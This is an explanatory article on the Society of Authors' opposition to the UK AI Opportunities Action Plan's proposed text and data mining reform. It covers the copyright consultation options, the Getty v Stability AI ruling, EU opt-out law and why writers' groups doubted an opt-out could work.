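# The Society of Authors' criticism of the UK government's AI Opportunities Action Plan

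## The Action Plan, recommendation 24 and the copyright law it would change

The AI Opportunities Action Plan is a set of 50 recommendations on artificial intelligence that the UK government published on 13 January 2025. Recommendation 24 called for changing the copyright rules on text and data mining, the automated analysis of large bodies of text or other data, which usually requires copying them. AI developers do this copying to train their models, and much of what they copy is protected by copyright. The creative industries strongly opposed the proposal, and the Society of Authors was among the opponents. The society belongs to the Creative Rights in AI Coalition, an alliance of more than 30 trade bodies that criticised the plan within days, as The Bookseller reported in *Creative Rights in AI Coalition criticises government for blindly following EU stance*. The government favoured a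 reform of this kind at the time, but dropped that preference in its *Report on Copyright and Artificial Intelligence* (2026).

The Society of Authors has worked on copyright since the novelist Walter Besant founded it in 1884. Its early campaigns in defence of "literary property" drew wide attention, according to the *Project Overview* of The Society of Authors, 1884–1914, an academic history project. The Society is now a trade union for writers of all types, illustrators and literary translators, with about 12,500 members. It gives them free advice, vets their contracts clause by clause, lobbies on their behalf and administers grants, prizes and literary estates, according to Literature Alliance Scotland's *Society of Authors in Scotland*. Publishers have their own bodies, some of which also belong to the Coalition.

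### The Action Plan and recommendation 24

Peter Kyle became Secretary of State for Science, Innovation and Technology when Labour took office in July 2024. In his foreword to the UK government's *AI Opportunities Action Plan* (2025), Kyle wrote that commissioning the plan was "one of my first acts". He asked Matt Clifford, whom the law firm BTO describes in *UK government publishes AI Opportunities Action Plan and invites views* as a tech entrepreneur and AI adviser, to find ways for AI to raise economic growth and improve public services. The plan has three parts: building the foundations (computing power, data, skills and regulation), spreading the use of AI through the economy, and backing British companies at the frontier, so that the country would be "an AI maker, not an AI taker". One of Clifford's stated principles was "Be on the side of innovators".

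Recommendation 24 is five sentences long and comes in the plan's pages on regulation. In it, Clifford asked the government to reform the text and data mining regime so that it would be "at least as competitive as the EU". He argued that uncertainty about intellectual property was holding back innovation, the country's ambitions for AI and the growth of the creative industries, and that it had "gone on too long". He also said the UK was "falling behind" because the EU had adopted an approach meant to support AI while leaving rightsholders in control of their content. Clifford gave no figures and cited no study for these claims, though other recommendations in the plan have footnotes to their evidence.

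Prime Minister Keir Starmer wrote that he was "happy to endorse it and take the recommendations forward" in the foreword to the UK government's response to the *AI Opportunities Action Plan* (2025), published the same day as the plan. The government was more guarded in the response's table of recommendations. It answered "Agree" to recommendations 23 and 25, and "Partially agree" to recommendation 13, for a copyright-cleared set of British media that AI developers could license. For recommendation 24 it wrote only "The government has launched a consultation", with a delivery date of the end of 2024, which had already passed. Elsewhere in the response it promised "a competitive copyright regime that supports both our AI sector and the creative industries", adopting Clifford's word "competitive" without formally accepting recommendation 24.

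### Why training a model involves copying

Copyright protects the way an author expresses something but leaves the facts and ideas free for anyone to use. A reader may go through a hundred novels, count the villains who are lawyers, and publish the total without permission. A computer doing the same job has to copy the novels first. As SCL, a society for technology law, explained in *UK government issues response to consultation about AI and IP*, making those copies infringes copyright unless a licence or an exception covers them, even if the user wants only the unprotected facts.

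Training a large AI model raises the same problem many times over. The UK government's 2026 report follows the copies through each stage:

- **Acquisition.** The developer assembles a dataset, often billions of items taken from the web, and downloads it. Section 17 of the Copyright, Designs and Patents Act 1988 treats a download as a copy, whatever the medium.
- **Pre-processing.** The developer removes duplicates and poor material, then breaks the text into small units and represents them as numbers. This may involve temporary copying on a large scale.
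- **Training.** A language model predicts missing words, or the next word, and the training process adjusts its weights, the numerical settings that determine its output. More copies may arise here.
- **Fine-tuning.** The developer trains the model again on a smaller, more specialised dataset, which somebody must also acquire and prepare.

A trained model can memorise some of its training texts, although it does not store them as a database would. Developers and rightsholders disagree about whether what the model retains counts as a copy. Either way, the developer downloads the works before training begins, and the Act generally requires the owner's permission for this unless an exception applies.

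Copyright is territorial, so the Act governs only copying done in the UK. A company that trains its model in the United States is subject to American law for the copies it makes there, and large AI firms told the government that they usually train there. This is why Clifford could treat copyright as something on which countries compete. It also means that UK law restricts small British developers the most, since they may be unable to train abroad.

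### What section 29A allows

UK law already has one exception written for data mining, section 29A of the *Copyright, Designs and Patents Act 1988*. The exception dates from 2014 and was meant to reduce costs for researchers. Anyone who meets its conditions may rely on it.

Whoever makes the copy must already have lawful access to the work, meaning they are entitled to read it. Researchers therefore still have to buy their subscriptions, according to the official guidance quoted in Swansea University's *What is text and data mining?*. The section removes the need for separate permission to mine works they are already permitted to read.

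Under the Act, the copy must be made for a "computational analysis" whose "sole" purpose is non-commercial research. *Text and Data Mining (TDM)*, the University of Sheffield's guide for its researchers, rules out any purpose that makes a profit directly or indirectly. The researcher must also acknowledge the work, unless that is impossible for practical or other reasons.

Giving the copy to another person without the owner's permission infringes copyright, and so does using it for any other purpose. If someone sells the copy, hires it out or offers it for sale, the law treats it as an infringing copy. Sheffield's researchers may publish their findings, such as word frequencies, but not the collection of texts they analysed.

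A university team can therefore mine a library of novels for a study of Victorian slang. It cannot pass its copies to a company, and a company training a chatbot for sale cannot use the section. That company needs a licence or another exception. Some developers cite the exception for temporary copies in section 28A, which has its own strict conditions.

A publisher cannot enforce a contract term that forbids copying that section 29A permits, and authors cannot opt out. Parliament has thus already accepted that some mining may go ahead against an author's wishes. Recommendation 24 reopened the question of whether commercial mining should also be permitted.

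### The broad exception of 2022

A Conservative government had tried to go much further. On 28 June 2022 it announced that anyone with lawful access to a work should be able to mine it without further permission. *Artificial Intelligence and IP*, its press release, presented the change as a use of the UK's freedom to set copyright law outside the EU. Rightsholders would still be able to charge for access to their works, but not extra for mining. SCL reported that the exception would cover any purpose, including commercial ones, and that rightsholders would not be able to opt out or exclude it by contract.

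The plan lasted seven months. On 17 January 2023 the House of Lords Communications and Digital Committee called for an immediate pause, according to Mondaq's *UK withdraws plans for broader text and data mining*. Two weeks later George Freeman, the minister responsible for AI and intellectual property, told MPs that "we will not be proceeding with the proposals". He said they had met "a huge response", which the government should have picked up before announcing them. He also said they came out after he had left government, in a period of turmoil, but the June 2022 press release quotes him supporting them as science minister.

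Freeman still thought there was a problem to solve. The minister told the debate that the EU, the United States, Japan and Singapore all had wider exemptions than the UK, and that researchers were struggling to find out whose permission they needed to use material on the internet. Damian Collins, a Conservative MP, answered that none of those exemptions was as wide as the British proposal. He said Singapore's came closest, and Singapore did not have a creative economy on the British scale. Freeman agreed that the rules had to suit the economy they regulated, and said creators "need the ability to just opt out."

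In a written answer of 2 May, *Copyright: Data Processing*, Freeman (2023) confirmed that the government had dropped the broad exception and would instead work with developers and rightsholders on a code of practice.

### The consultation's four options

Labour returned to the question on 17 December 2024 with a consultation paper, *Copyright and Artificial Intelligence* (2024), and invited responses until 25 February 2025. The government wanted rightsholders to control their works and have a means of being paid for them, and AI developers to have easy and lawful access to large amounts of material. It also wanted transparency, meaning clearer rules and more disclosure by developers of what they train on. The paper compared four options against these aims.

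Option 0 was to leave copyright law unchanged. The government thought this would prolong a dispute in which rightsholders struggled to enforce their rights and developers, especially small ones, faced legal risk. The Intellectual Property Office's *Summary assessment of options*, an annex to the consultation, states that the government had already rejected this option but would still hear views on it.

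Under Option 1, developers would always need an express licence to train on copyright works. The rule would cover any firm offering services in the UK, wherever it trained its models. This option was the clearest route to payment for creators. The government objected that it would make the UK much less competitive than the EU or the United States, could keep some of the most capable models out of the country, and might not increase licensing.

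Option 2 was a broad exception, similar to the abandoned 2022 plan. It would have let developers mine works for any purpose without permission and with few or no restrictions. The government accepted that this would help developers, but rightsholders would lose control and payment, and the change might conflict with the UK's treaty obligations.

Option 3 was a copyright exception with an opt-out. Developers could mine any work to which they had lawful access, including for commercial purposes, unless the rightsholder had expressly reserved the right, in which case they would need a licence. The government undertook not to introduce the exception without new transparency measures. It acknowledged that the tools for reserving rights were not yet good enough, and said the change could take effect once they were.

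The government favoured option 3 of the four. It called this option "the primary object of this consultation" and set out the details under the heading "Our proposed approach"; in its annex, the Intellectual Property Office calls it "our preferred option". The evidence for that preference was thin. The Office rates the overall effect of option 3 as positive but puts no money value on it, and notes that a 2021 consultation had produced almost no quantitative evidence. Linklaters, in *UK government proposes copyright and AI reform mirroring EU approach*, judged it very likely that the law was heading towards option 3.

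Option 3 followed Article 4 of the EU's 2019 copyright directive. That article lets anyone with lawful access to a work mine it for any purpose unless the rightsholder has expressly reserved the right, in machine-readable form if the work is online.

Clifford's plan appeared just under four weeks after the consultation opened, with six weeks still to run. Recommendation 24 asked for rules "at least as competitive as the EU", which ruled out two of the four options on the government's own reasoning. Requiring licences in all cases would leave the UK less competitive than the EU, as would keeping the existing law, whose exception covers only non-commercial research. The words "at least" allowed the broad exception of option 2, but Clifford had praised the EU for letting rightsholders keep control, which points to option 3. The trade publication Complete Music Update observed in *Copyright group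 says UK's AI Opportunities Action Plan stance on data mining* (2025) that the plan backed an EU-style exception while ministers were "supposedly scrutinising that proposal".

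## Whether UK copyright law was uncertain, as the plan said

Clifford began his case for recommendation 24 by claiming that "current uncertainty around intellectual property" was holding the country back. The Society of Authors and its allies replied that the law was clear and that AI companies were ignoring it. Both were partly right, because they meant different kinds of uncertainty.

### The response in January 2025

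The Society does not seem to have issued its own statement on the Action Plan that month. The nearest thing is a survey it ran to gather evidence for its consultation response. *The Society of Authors survey*, in the newsletter againstthebox, quotes the Society as warning that the government's plan would worsen a "value transfer" from creative professionals to the AI and technology sectors. This complaint is more about money than the state of the law.

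The Society had already told AI companies in an earlier letter that their unlicensed use of books was "plainly against UK law", according to The Bookseller's *Society of Authors writes to AI firms demanding appropriate remuneration and consent*. It gave the companies "express notice" that its members did not authorise such use, and asked them to negotiate licences.

The Society of Authors took its position on the plan as a member of the Creative Rights in AI Coalition. On 15 January 2025, two days after the plan appeared, the Coalition asked for an assurance that every option in the consultation was still open and warned against copying the EU. It also rejected Clifford's premise that the law was unclear, stating that "there is no 'uncertainty' in the UK text and data mining regime". The Coalition said that commercial mining needed a licence, and that the only thing in doubt was who had used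 British works without one and how they had obtained them. The signatories included Getty Images, the Financial Times and the Society of Editors.

Nicola Solomon, the Society's former chief executive of 13 years, criticised the consultation in The Bookseller the same week, though no longer on the Society's behalf. She said big tech had "beguiled" the government, and that "copyright law has always been there". In meetings with officials, creators' groups had repeatedly asked technology companies to explain why training on pirated books was not infringement, but Solomon said the companies "have never done it". Their silence suggests a weak case, though a company that expects to be sued has other reasons not to set out its defence in a meeting.

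Publishers took the same view of the law. Dan Conway, chief executive of the Publishers Association, told The Bookseller that the government should consider enforcing the "existing gold standard copyright regime" and adding transparency rules. A month later Anna Ganley, the Society's current chief executive, was among the first to sign an open letter against what it called "Clause 24" (againstthebox, 2025, *Open letter*). The signatories accused Clifford of wanting to end copyright protection "as we know it". This accusation overstated the recommendation, which praised the EU for leaving rightsholders in control.

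### The plan's argument, step by step

Clifford did not set out recommendation 24 as a formal argument, but it contains one:

1. The law on text and data mining is uncertain.
2. This uncertainty holds back both AI and the creative industries.
3. A regime like the EU's would remove it.
4. The UK should therefore reform its law along those lines.

Clifford said outright that UK copyright law was uncertain and that the uncertainty did harm. He also praised the EU's approach, which implied that the EU had a solution. The Coalition denied that the law was uncertain. It also denied that the EU had a solution, since the EU was still working out how to apply its own rules. It objected less to the idea that uncertainty does harm, though its own complaint was that creators could not find out who had used their work.

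Uncertainty alone would not justify a new exception, because Parliament could instead make the law certain by declaring that commercial training always needs a licence, which was option 1 in the consultation. Clifford's case for an exception also needed his claim that the UK was "falling behind". That claim does not depend on uncertainty, because even a clear ban on unlicensed commercial mining would make the UK less attractive to developers than the EU. The Coalition could therefore win the argument about uncertainty without rebutting the one about competitiveness.

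### Three firms and one library of novels

People can be unsure what the copyright rule is, how it applies to models trained abroad, or which works a developer used. Clifford did not say which kind of uncertainty he meant. An example of three hypothetical developers training on the same novels shows how these differ.

Suppose a British company downloads ten thousand novels onto servers in London, without a licence, to train a chatbot it plans to sell. Each download is a copy. Section 29A does not permit these copies, because it covers mining for "non-commercial purposes only", as the law firm DLA Piper (2026) puts it. Section 28A protects only copies that are transient or incidental, and a library kept on a server for months is hard to describe as either. So the company needs a licence, as the Coalition said. No British court has ruled on such a case, but the company would have little basis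 in the Act for arguing otherwise.

Suppose a university team trains a model on the novels to study how plots work, and two years later its members start a company to sell the model. Section 29A covered the copies while the project was academic. The company cannot take over the collection of novels, because the team is not allowed to pass its copies on. Whether the company can sell the model is less clear. If the model contains no copy of any novel, the company may have no copy to misuse, and section 29A has no rule about selling what researchers learned from lawful mining. If the team's members had a company in mind from the start, a court might also have to decide whether research was ever their "sole" purpose.

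The plan's complaint is persuasive in the case of the university team, and some academics with no AI product to sell agreed with it. RAi UK (2025), a network of researchers on responsible AI, told the consultation that the copyright framework "is not clear or user-friendly". CREATe's *Copyright and AI* (2025), written by copyright scholars, proposed a clearer exception that would avoid "the fork of commercial vs non-commercial research". But it also said that EU law requires this distinction, so on its account, copying the EU would be a poor way to remove it.

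The last developer is an American company that trains its model on the novels in California and then sells it to British customers. American law governs the copying, and UK law applies to what the company brings into the country. In January 2025 it was unclear whether a trained model could itself be an illegal import, and a judge first ruled on the question ten months later. CREATe's scholars called the wider problem the "vexed issue of extraterritoriality".

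### Getty Images v Stability AI

Getty Images, a picture agency, sued Stability AI, alleging that it had scraped millions of photographs from Getty's websites to train the image generator Stable Diffusion. Mrs Justice Joanna Smith gave judgment in the High Court on 4 November 2025 (*Getty Images v Stability AI*, 2025). Catherine Keeling, a lawyer at Ropes & Gray, called it the first UK judgment on copyright and the training of generative AI (Keeling, in *Getty Image loses copyright infringement claim against Stability AI*). The case might have settled whether training without a licence is lawful, but Getty had dropped its claim about training before the judgment.

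Getty dropped its claim about the training of Stability's model shortly before closing submissions, accepting that there was no evidence the training had taken place in the UK. It also dropped its claim about the images the model produced, because Stability had blocked the prompts in question, which gave Getty most of what it wanted.

That left Getty's argument about imports. Sections 22 and 23 of the Act forbid anyone to import or trade in an article which they know, or have reason to believe, is an "infringing copy". Under section 27(3), an article made abroad can count as one if making it in the UK would have infringed copyright. Getty accepted that Stable Diffusion did not store any of its photographs, but argued that the model was still an infringing copy because making it had involved copying them, which would have infringed copyright if Stability had done it in the UK.

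Smith agreed with Getty on one point, that an "article" could be intangible. Stability had argued that it must be a physical object. She reasoned that people now keep electronic copies in the cloud and that courts generally read statutes in the light of later technology. Section 17 of the Act, she wrote, was meant to cover "any means of storing electronic copies". A British company therefore could not escape the Act by keeping its copies of novels in rented cloud storage.

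She rejected the rest. In her view, an infringing copy must contain a copy at some time. In an earlier case, Sony v Ball (2004), a memory chip held copied data for a fraction of a second, and the court treated the chip as an infringing copy for only that long. Stable Diffusion's weights did not meet even that test. *Copyright infringement and AI insights from Stability AI v Getty* (Sookman, 2025) quotes her conclusion that they "have never contained or stored an infringing copy". She wrote that Stability's copying during development was "of no relevance" to this question.

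Getty lost on copyright but won a limited trade mark claim over early versions of the model that produced images with iStock watermarks. According to New Law Journal's *NLJ this week*, developers may avoid liability by training abroad if the model stores no copies.

### What the court left open

The court never decided whether it is lawful to train AI in the UK on copyright works without a licence. In a further High Court ruling on 16 December, *Getty Images (US), Inc & Ors v Stability AI Ltd* (2025), Smith dismissed the training claim but had the order record that Getty had pursued it up to closing submissions and then abandoned it. She did this so that nobody could later suggest the court had "actually adjudicated" on it.

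Smith's decision on imports also rests on the facts about one model, Stable Diffusion. Getty did not argue that the model had memorised its photographs, and there was no evidence that it had. The law firm Faegre Drinker, in *First major judgment on how UK copyright law applies to artificial intelligence* (2025), noted that the ruling leaves other possibilities open. A language model that can reproduce long passages of a novel would raise a question that Smith did not have to answer.

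A German court has since ruled in favour of rightsholders on whether an AI model can contain copies of the works it was trained on. GEMA, which collects royalties for musicians, sued the American music generator Suno over six compositions. The Munich court held that Suno's model contained copies of them because users could extract the originals, and compared the model to an MP3 file, which also stores music imperfectly. After 30 pages on the American doctrine of fair use, it also ruled on the copying Suno had done in the United States. The Freelance's *German court finds ‘AI’ outfit liable for copyright* (2026), from a branch of the National Union of Journalists, reported that the judgment "directly contradicted" the one in Getty. The two rulings conflict less than that suggests, since the Munich court had evidence of memorisation and Smith had none. A German ruling does not bind an English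 court, but a British author whose book can be extracted from a chatbot now has an argument that Getty did not make.

Smith gave Getty permission to appeal the point she did decide, describing it as a question "on which the minds of reasonable lawyers may differ" and one that no court had considered before. The appeal reached the Court of Appeal in November 2026, and no ruling had been reported by early December. The ruling will not settle every question about AI and copyright in the UK, as the law firm Pinsent Masons points out in *Why Getty’s appeal won’t address all UK AI copyright questions*.

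So the American company selling its model in Britain faced legal uncertainty when Clifford wrote the plan, and still faces some. An EU-style exception would have removed much of it. The test for imports is whether making the model in the UK would have infringed copyright, so a rule permitting the copying in the UK would also protect the imported model, except for works whose owners had opted out. A law requiring a licence for every model sold in the UK would have been just as clear, though it would have had the opposite effect.

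### "Disputed" law and unknown books

Clifford's plan described the law as uncertain. Replying to the government's critics, a spokesperson for the Department for Culture, Media and Sport told The Bookseller that "the application of copyright law to AI is disputed", and that the resulting uncertainty was holding back both the AI and creative sectors.

The law was certainly disputed. A witness told a committee of the UK Parliament that many rightsholders were getting nothing from the deals AI companies made, because the companies did not believe they needed permission to use the works. As an example, the witness cited Getty's agreement with the AI search company Perplexity, which gave Perplexity access to good pictures and their descriptive data but was not the same as a copyright licence. But people can dispute a clear rule, especially when obeying it would cost them a lot. In its *Written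 evidence (AIC0001)*, the Creative Rights in AI Coalition argued that developers had simply been "ignoring copyright protections". That is the better description for the British company with its London servers, though the government's view that the law was uncertain has more support where the dispute is about imported models.

Authors cannot enforce even a clear rule unless they know that a company has copied their work. Ganley made this point in a 2026 article for the Fabian Society, a left-wing think tank (Ganley, in *Great exploitations*). No law required developers to disclose their training data, so authors did not know whether or how companies had used their work, and this made it "almost impossible to seek redress". The Society and the Creators' Rights Alliance had written to more than 70 technology companies and received very few answers. Even Getty, which had far more money than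 most novelists, could not show that the training had happened in the UK. A new copyright exception would not help with this problem unless it came with the disclosure rules the government had promised.

The few companies that answered the Society said they needed no licence because of "fair use". Ganley replied that fair use, and its British counterpart fair dealing, apply only to a handful of non-commercial cases. That is too sweeping, because American fair use can cover commercial copying, and British fair dealing allows a newspaper sold for profit to quote from a novel it reviews. But UK law has no general fair use defence, only specific exceptions, and none of them plainly covers training a commercial model.

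Ganley concluded that the UK has a "gold standard copyright framework" and that "we don't need any changes to it". But in the same article Ganley asked for compulsory disclosure of training materials, auditable records and labels on AI-generated work, all of which would need new rules. The claim makes sense if it means that authors' existing rights should stay as they are. Even then, the Getty ruling is a problem, because if the Court of Appeal upholds Smith's decision, a company will be able to train a model on British novels in California and sell it in London, provided the model stores no copies. Unless the Act is changed, the novelists will have no claim over the import.

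### Whether ministers had already decided

The critics also objected that Starmer announced he would take forward all of Clifford's recommendations while the consultation was still open. The law firm Taylor Wessing, in *UK government's AI SWOT analysis is heavily in favour of AI opportunities* (2025), also read the government's response as accepting all 50, with slight reservations about two. Conway said it was "imperative" that recommendation 24 should not be "a fait accompli", and the Coalition asked for its assurance for the same reason.

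They had reasons to worry, some of which predated the plan. Solomon said that before the consultation, the government had called creative organisations together and asked whether an opt-out would work, "and we all said, 'No.'" The government then made the opt-out its preferred option. The Coalition wanted the existing law properly enforced, with transparency rules added. None of the consultation's four options quite matched this. The closest was to leave the law alone, which the government had already rejected.

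In its defence, the government had never formally agreed to recommendation 24. Ministers may consult on a proposal they favour if they are still willing to change their minds. The culture department's spokesperson told The Bookseller that the government "will not rush into decisions" without a practical plan that gave creators more control and a better chance of payment. This did not answer the Coalition's request, since a government can delay a decision and still make the one it originally intended.

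The government gave up its preference for the opt-out in March 2026, so Recommendation 24 had not been a fait accompli. Advanced Television's *WGGB welcomes government report on copyright, AI* (2026) quotes Ellie Peers, general secretary of the Writers' Guild of Great Britain, as saying the government had "listened to the voices of thousands of creators". Peers credited the change to "collective action", not to the openness of the consultation.

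## Why the Society rejected an opt-out

The government's preferred option would have let AI developers train on any work they could lawfully read, unless the rightsholder had objected. The Society of Authors wanted developers to ask permission first and to pay. Writers' groups also doubted that an opt-out could work, because the tools for objecting apply to only some copies of a book.

### Consent, payment and silence

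An author consents by agreeing to a particular use before it happens. Under an opt-out, anyone may use the work until the author objects in the required form. Consent is separate from payment. An author may give a work away under an open licence, and the law sometimes provides payment without consent. British authors, for example, receive a small fee when public libraries lend their books but cannot forbid the loans.

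Creators' groups wanted control as well as money. In August 2024 the Creators' Rights Alliance, an umbrella body that Ganley was chairing by 2025, wrote to AI firms saying that creators might withhold consent on "ethical and/or economic grounds". A fee would not satisfy a novelist who objects to AI altogether.

Under current UK law, a developer who wants to train a commercial chatbot on a novel in the UK needs the copyright holder's permission, and silence doesn't count as permission. Developers seem to have rarely asked for it. ALCS, which collects licence fees for British authors, received 13,500 responses to a survey of its members. Of those who knew their work had been used to train AI, only 7% had given permission.

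Option 3 would have let AI developers use an author's work unless the author objected. Developers would still have needed a licence from authors who objected, so the change would mostly have affected people who said nothing. Some of them would have been happy for AI companies to use their books, but others would never have heard of text and data mining, or would not have known that they had inherited the copyright in a relative's novels.

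### How the EU opt-out works

The government modelled Option 3 on Article 4 of the EU's 2019 copyright directive, so European experience is the best evidence of how it might have worked. Under Article 4(3), rightsholders must reserve their rights "in an appropriate manner", such as by machine-readable means for work published online. The directive does not prescribe specific wording or a file type, and the law firm Simmons & Simmons wrote in *How can AI and copyright co-exist?* (2025) that this had caused legal uncertainty.

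In 2024, the EU's AI Act added duties for companies that supply general-purpose models, such as those behind chatbots. They must have a policy for identifying and respecting reservations, and must publish a "sufficiently detailed summary" of their training content. A company that ignores a valid reservation risks a fine of up to 3% of its worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher, according to Wolters Kluwer's *Kneschke vs. LAION*.

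The Coalition's January statement conflated the two laws, but the opt-out comes from the directive. The UK could therefore require disclosure without creating an exception. The European Writers' Council recommended this in *EWC urges UK Government* (2025) and called the EU's exception a mistake the UK should not repeat.

The Council also denied that Article 4 covers generative AI at all. It argued that mining extracts information from texts, whereas training also takes in the way an author writes, which is what copyright protects. European courts have so far treated training as a form of mining, according to Open Future's *LAION Round 2* (2025). Maciej Szpunar, an Advocate General who advises the EU's Court of Justice, took a similar view in his *Opinion of Advocate General Szpunar* (November 2026). He found that applying the exception to training does not unreasonably prejudice rightsholders.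 The Court does not have to follow his advice.

### What counts as a valid reservation

Courts have disagreed about what a rightsholder must do to opt out. In the leading case, the photographer Robert Kneschke sued LAION, a non-profit that had compiled a dataset of more than 5.85 billion images with descriptions. LAION had downloaded one of his photographs from a picture agency's website, whose terms of use, written in ordinary language, forbade automated downloading. In 2024 the first court to hear the case suggested that such terms might be machine-readable, since AI models can now interpret ordinary language.

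The Hamburg appeal court disagreed on 10 December 2025. It held that a reservation counts only if software can interpret it and automatically leave the work out. The agency's terms were not machine-readable by that test in 2021, when LAION copied the photograph. The court was judging 2021 technology, and Open Future doubted that it would reach the same conclusion about copying done in 2025. The rightsholder must prove that the reservation was machine-readable when the work was copied, according to ECIJA's *The Higher Regional Court of Hamburg strengthens the European model* (2026). Hogan Lovells' *Robert Kneschke v. LAION e.V* lists the case as pending at Germany's Federal Court of Justice.

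A Danish court had been more lenient in October 2025, accepting a ban on scraping that a website had set out in a publicly accessible policy. A year earlier, a court in Amsterdam had required such a ban to be in a form that automated systems could detect and process in practice. Neither case was about AI training, but the same written ban might protect a writer in Denmark and not in the Netherlands.

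The Society's own letters to AI companies may not have been enough either. Lewis Silkin's *Creative society letters to AI companies* (2024) suggested they might serve as an express reservation under Article 4. The Hamburg ruling makes this harder to argue for books published online, because a web crawler cannot find a letter.

### One novel in four places

Writers' groups gave four reasons for opposing an opt-out. They argued that authors do not control most copies of their work, that individuals would have to do the work of reserving their rights, that nobody can detect a breach without disclosure, and that a default permission weakens an author's position when negotiating a licence.

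Suppose a novelist does not want AI companies to train on any of her novel. She has posted the full text on her own website. A bookshop has put the opening chapters online as a sample, reviewers quote passages on their own sites, and a pirate site offers the whole book.

She could use a robots.txt file, which lists the parts of a website that crawlers should stay out of. More than half of news publishers block the main AI crawlers this way, and developers generally comply, according to the government's consultation paper. But only the person who runs a website can add the file, and it cannot single out individual works.

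She could also mark the book as unavailable for training in its metadata, the information attached to the file. People who share files online often remove this metadata, deliberately or not.

Or she could enter the novel in a central register. Sebastian Posth, who helped develop an international standard for identifying digital content, described one version to the Culture, Media and Sport Committee and the Science, Innovation and Technology Committee (*Oral evidence*, 2025). Software calculates a short code from the contents of a file, and the owner publishes a declaration under that code. A developer with the same or a similar file can calculate the same or a similar code and look up the owner's wishes.

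If developers check for each kind of reservation and obey it, the tools reach these copies:

| Copy of the novel | robots.txt | Metadata | Central register |
|---|---|---|---|
| Author's own website | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Bookshop's sample | Only if the shop blocks crawlers | Only if the shop keeps it in the file | Perhaps, if she registers the sample too |
| Quotations on other sites | Only where the site blocks crawlers | No | Unlikely |
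| Pirated copy | No | Unlikely | Yes, if the text closely matches hers |

An author has full control only over her own website. According to Grünecker's *AI and Copyright*, the Hamburg court accepted that a picture agency's reservation of rights can in principle benefit the photographer, so a bookshop's might benefit an author. But the shop has its own interests, including search traffic. Owen Meredith, who heads a trade body for British news publishers, told a House of Lords committee that publishers could not keep their work out of Google's AI summaries without also dropping out of its search results (Communications and Digital Committee's *Corrected oral evidence* (2025)).

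The pirated copy matters most and the quotations least, since many of the quotations are lawful anyway and none replaces the book. Even if the author had never opted out, a developer would probably have had no right to train on the pirated copy under option 3, because the exception required lawful access. But she would have difficulty finding out that a developer had used it.

A register is the best answer to the complaint about control, but it works less well when a work changes form. Ed Newton-Rex, a choral composer who runs the campaign group Fairly Trained, told the Communications and Digital Committee in December 2025 that choirs buy his sheet music, record it and broadcast it without telling him. He therefore has no chance to opt those recordings out. The novelist would have similar trouble with an audiobook, because the sound file would not match her text.

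The government acknowledged that unmarked copies were a problem. It suggested that if one copy carried a reservation, developers might have to avoid the others too, and it promised to wait for better tools. Progress on those tools has been slow. A working group at the Internet Engineering Task Force, which sets technical standards for the internet, has been trying to agree on terms for AI opt-outs. According to Open Future, the group's draft defined two terms by December 2025, but there was no consensus on either. Companies had launched rival systems, and the European Commission was consulting on which systems AI developers should have to recognise.

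### Who does the work

Even good tools require authors to know about them and use them. The novelist Kate Mosse said the opt-out "won't work" because it put too much of the burden on creators (The Bookseller, *Kate Mosse criticises new government proposal on AI*). Isabelle Doran, chief executive of the Association of Photographers, told the Lords committee that her members' archives held about 440,000 images each on average, and that adding metadata to that many had taken them a great deal of time and money. Novelists have far fewer works to mark, but also less money to pay someone to do it. Ganley told the same hearing that authors' median income from book sales was £7,000.

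Newton-Rex had run an opt-out scheme at an AI company. Fewer than 10% of the people who could opt out did so, which he attributed to missed emails and confusion about what the choice meant. This is his account of a single scheme, and some of those who did not opt out may have been content to take part. But when DACS, which licenses visual artists' work, surveyed 1,000 artists, 84% said they would license their work to AI companies if they were paid. Presumably, few of them would mean to give it away by not opting out.

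An author who opts out late may gain little. Doran said that, as far as her association knew, image models could not unlearn what they had trained on. A new entry in a register would affect the next model, but the existing one would stay on sale.

Collective licensing would spare authors much of the work of protecting their rights individually. The Copyright Licensing Agency, which sells licences to copy books and magazines, told the Lords committee that it planned to launch a licence for AI training within a year. Authors and publishers would choose whether to join, and the agency would share out the revenue through bodies such as ALCS, which has about 130,000 members. Under option 3, such bodies could also have reserved rights on their members' behalf, though the government admitted in its consultation paper that they might struggle to do so for a whole catalogue. Collective licensing does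 not require a new exception, however, and authors who belong to no such body would still have to protect their rights themselves.

### Finding out who complied

An opt-out is of little use if the author cannot tell whether a company respected it. SAA, which represents screenwriters' and directors' collecting societies, says AI companies in the EU still use works whose owners have opted out. It cites the growing number of court cases, which reflects suspected breaches rather than actual ones.

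Like Company, a Hungarian web publisher, had this difficulty in the case on which Szpunar advised. It alleged that Google had trained its Gemini models on the company's articles. In the Court of Justice of the European Union's *Conclusiones del Abogado General ante el Tribunal de Justicia* (2026), Szpunar recommended that the Court decline to answer the questions about training, partly because there was no evidence that Google had trained on those articles. Getty had also lacked enough evidence for its claim about training. A European author may therefore have to prove that a company copied the work and that the reservation was machine-readable at the time.

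The government had promised transparency duties alongside option 3, but their usefulness would have depended on how much detail they required. Tom Kiehl, chief executive of UK Music, told the Lords committee that the EU's disclosure rules were not "sufficiently granular". A novelist could not tell from a general summary of training data whether her book was in it. But Viscount Colville, a member of the committee, said it had heard that listing every web address could be too burdensome for small AI developers.

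The lack of disclosure is a weaker argument against an opt-out than the Society's allies suggested, because it already causes authors the same problem under the existing consent rule. It does strongly support the case for disclosure under either system.

### What an author could charge

The government expected an opt-out to encourage licensing. A news publisher, for example, could reserve its rights and then negotiate a fee, while developers used other, "usually lower value" material for free. A novelist who reserved her rights could still legally refuse, as she can now, but developers would have less reason to pay for her books because they could train for free on thousands of novels whose authors had not reserved their rights. A famous author whose books developers particularly wanted would lose less than an obscure one.

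This is plausible, but there is little evidence either way. The government said it was unclear how far the EU's approach had led to more licensing. Newton-Rex counted at least 30 large deals between AI companies and rightsholders by the end of 2024, and said HarperCollins had licensed books for $5,000 each. Ganley said such book deals required the author's consent and gave authors a single payment for permanent use.

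An opt-out also helps only people who can bargain after using it. In *The first AI opinion and the bargaining position it assumes*, the competition scholar Schrepel (2026) criticised Szpunar's opinion for assuming that press publishers have bargaining power, though no competition authority has found that they do. Individual novelists would usually have less bargaining power than a press publisher.

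### The case against licensing everything

Developers replied that consent for every work is impractical at the scale they need. Vinous Ali of the Startup Coalition, which has about 4,000 start-ups in its network, told the two Commons committees that models learn from millions or perhaps billions of pieces of data. James Smith, whose company Human Native AI arranges data licences, said that to clear the rights in a single television programme, its makers might need agreement from writers, producers and performers, from the owners of any background music, and even for a Coke can on a table. Until recently, nobody had mentioned AI training in those contracts.

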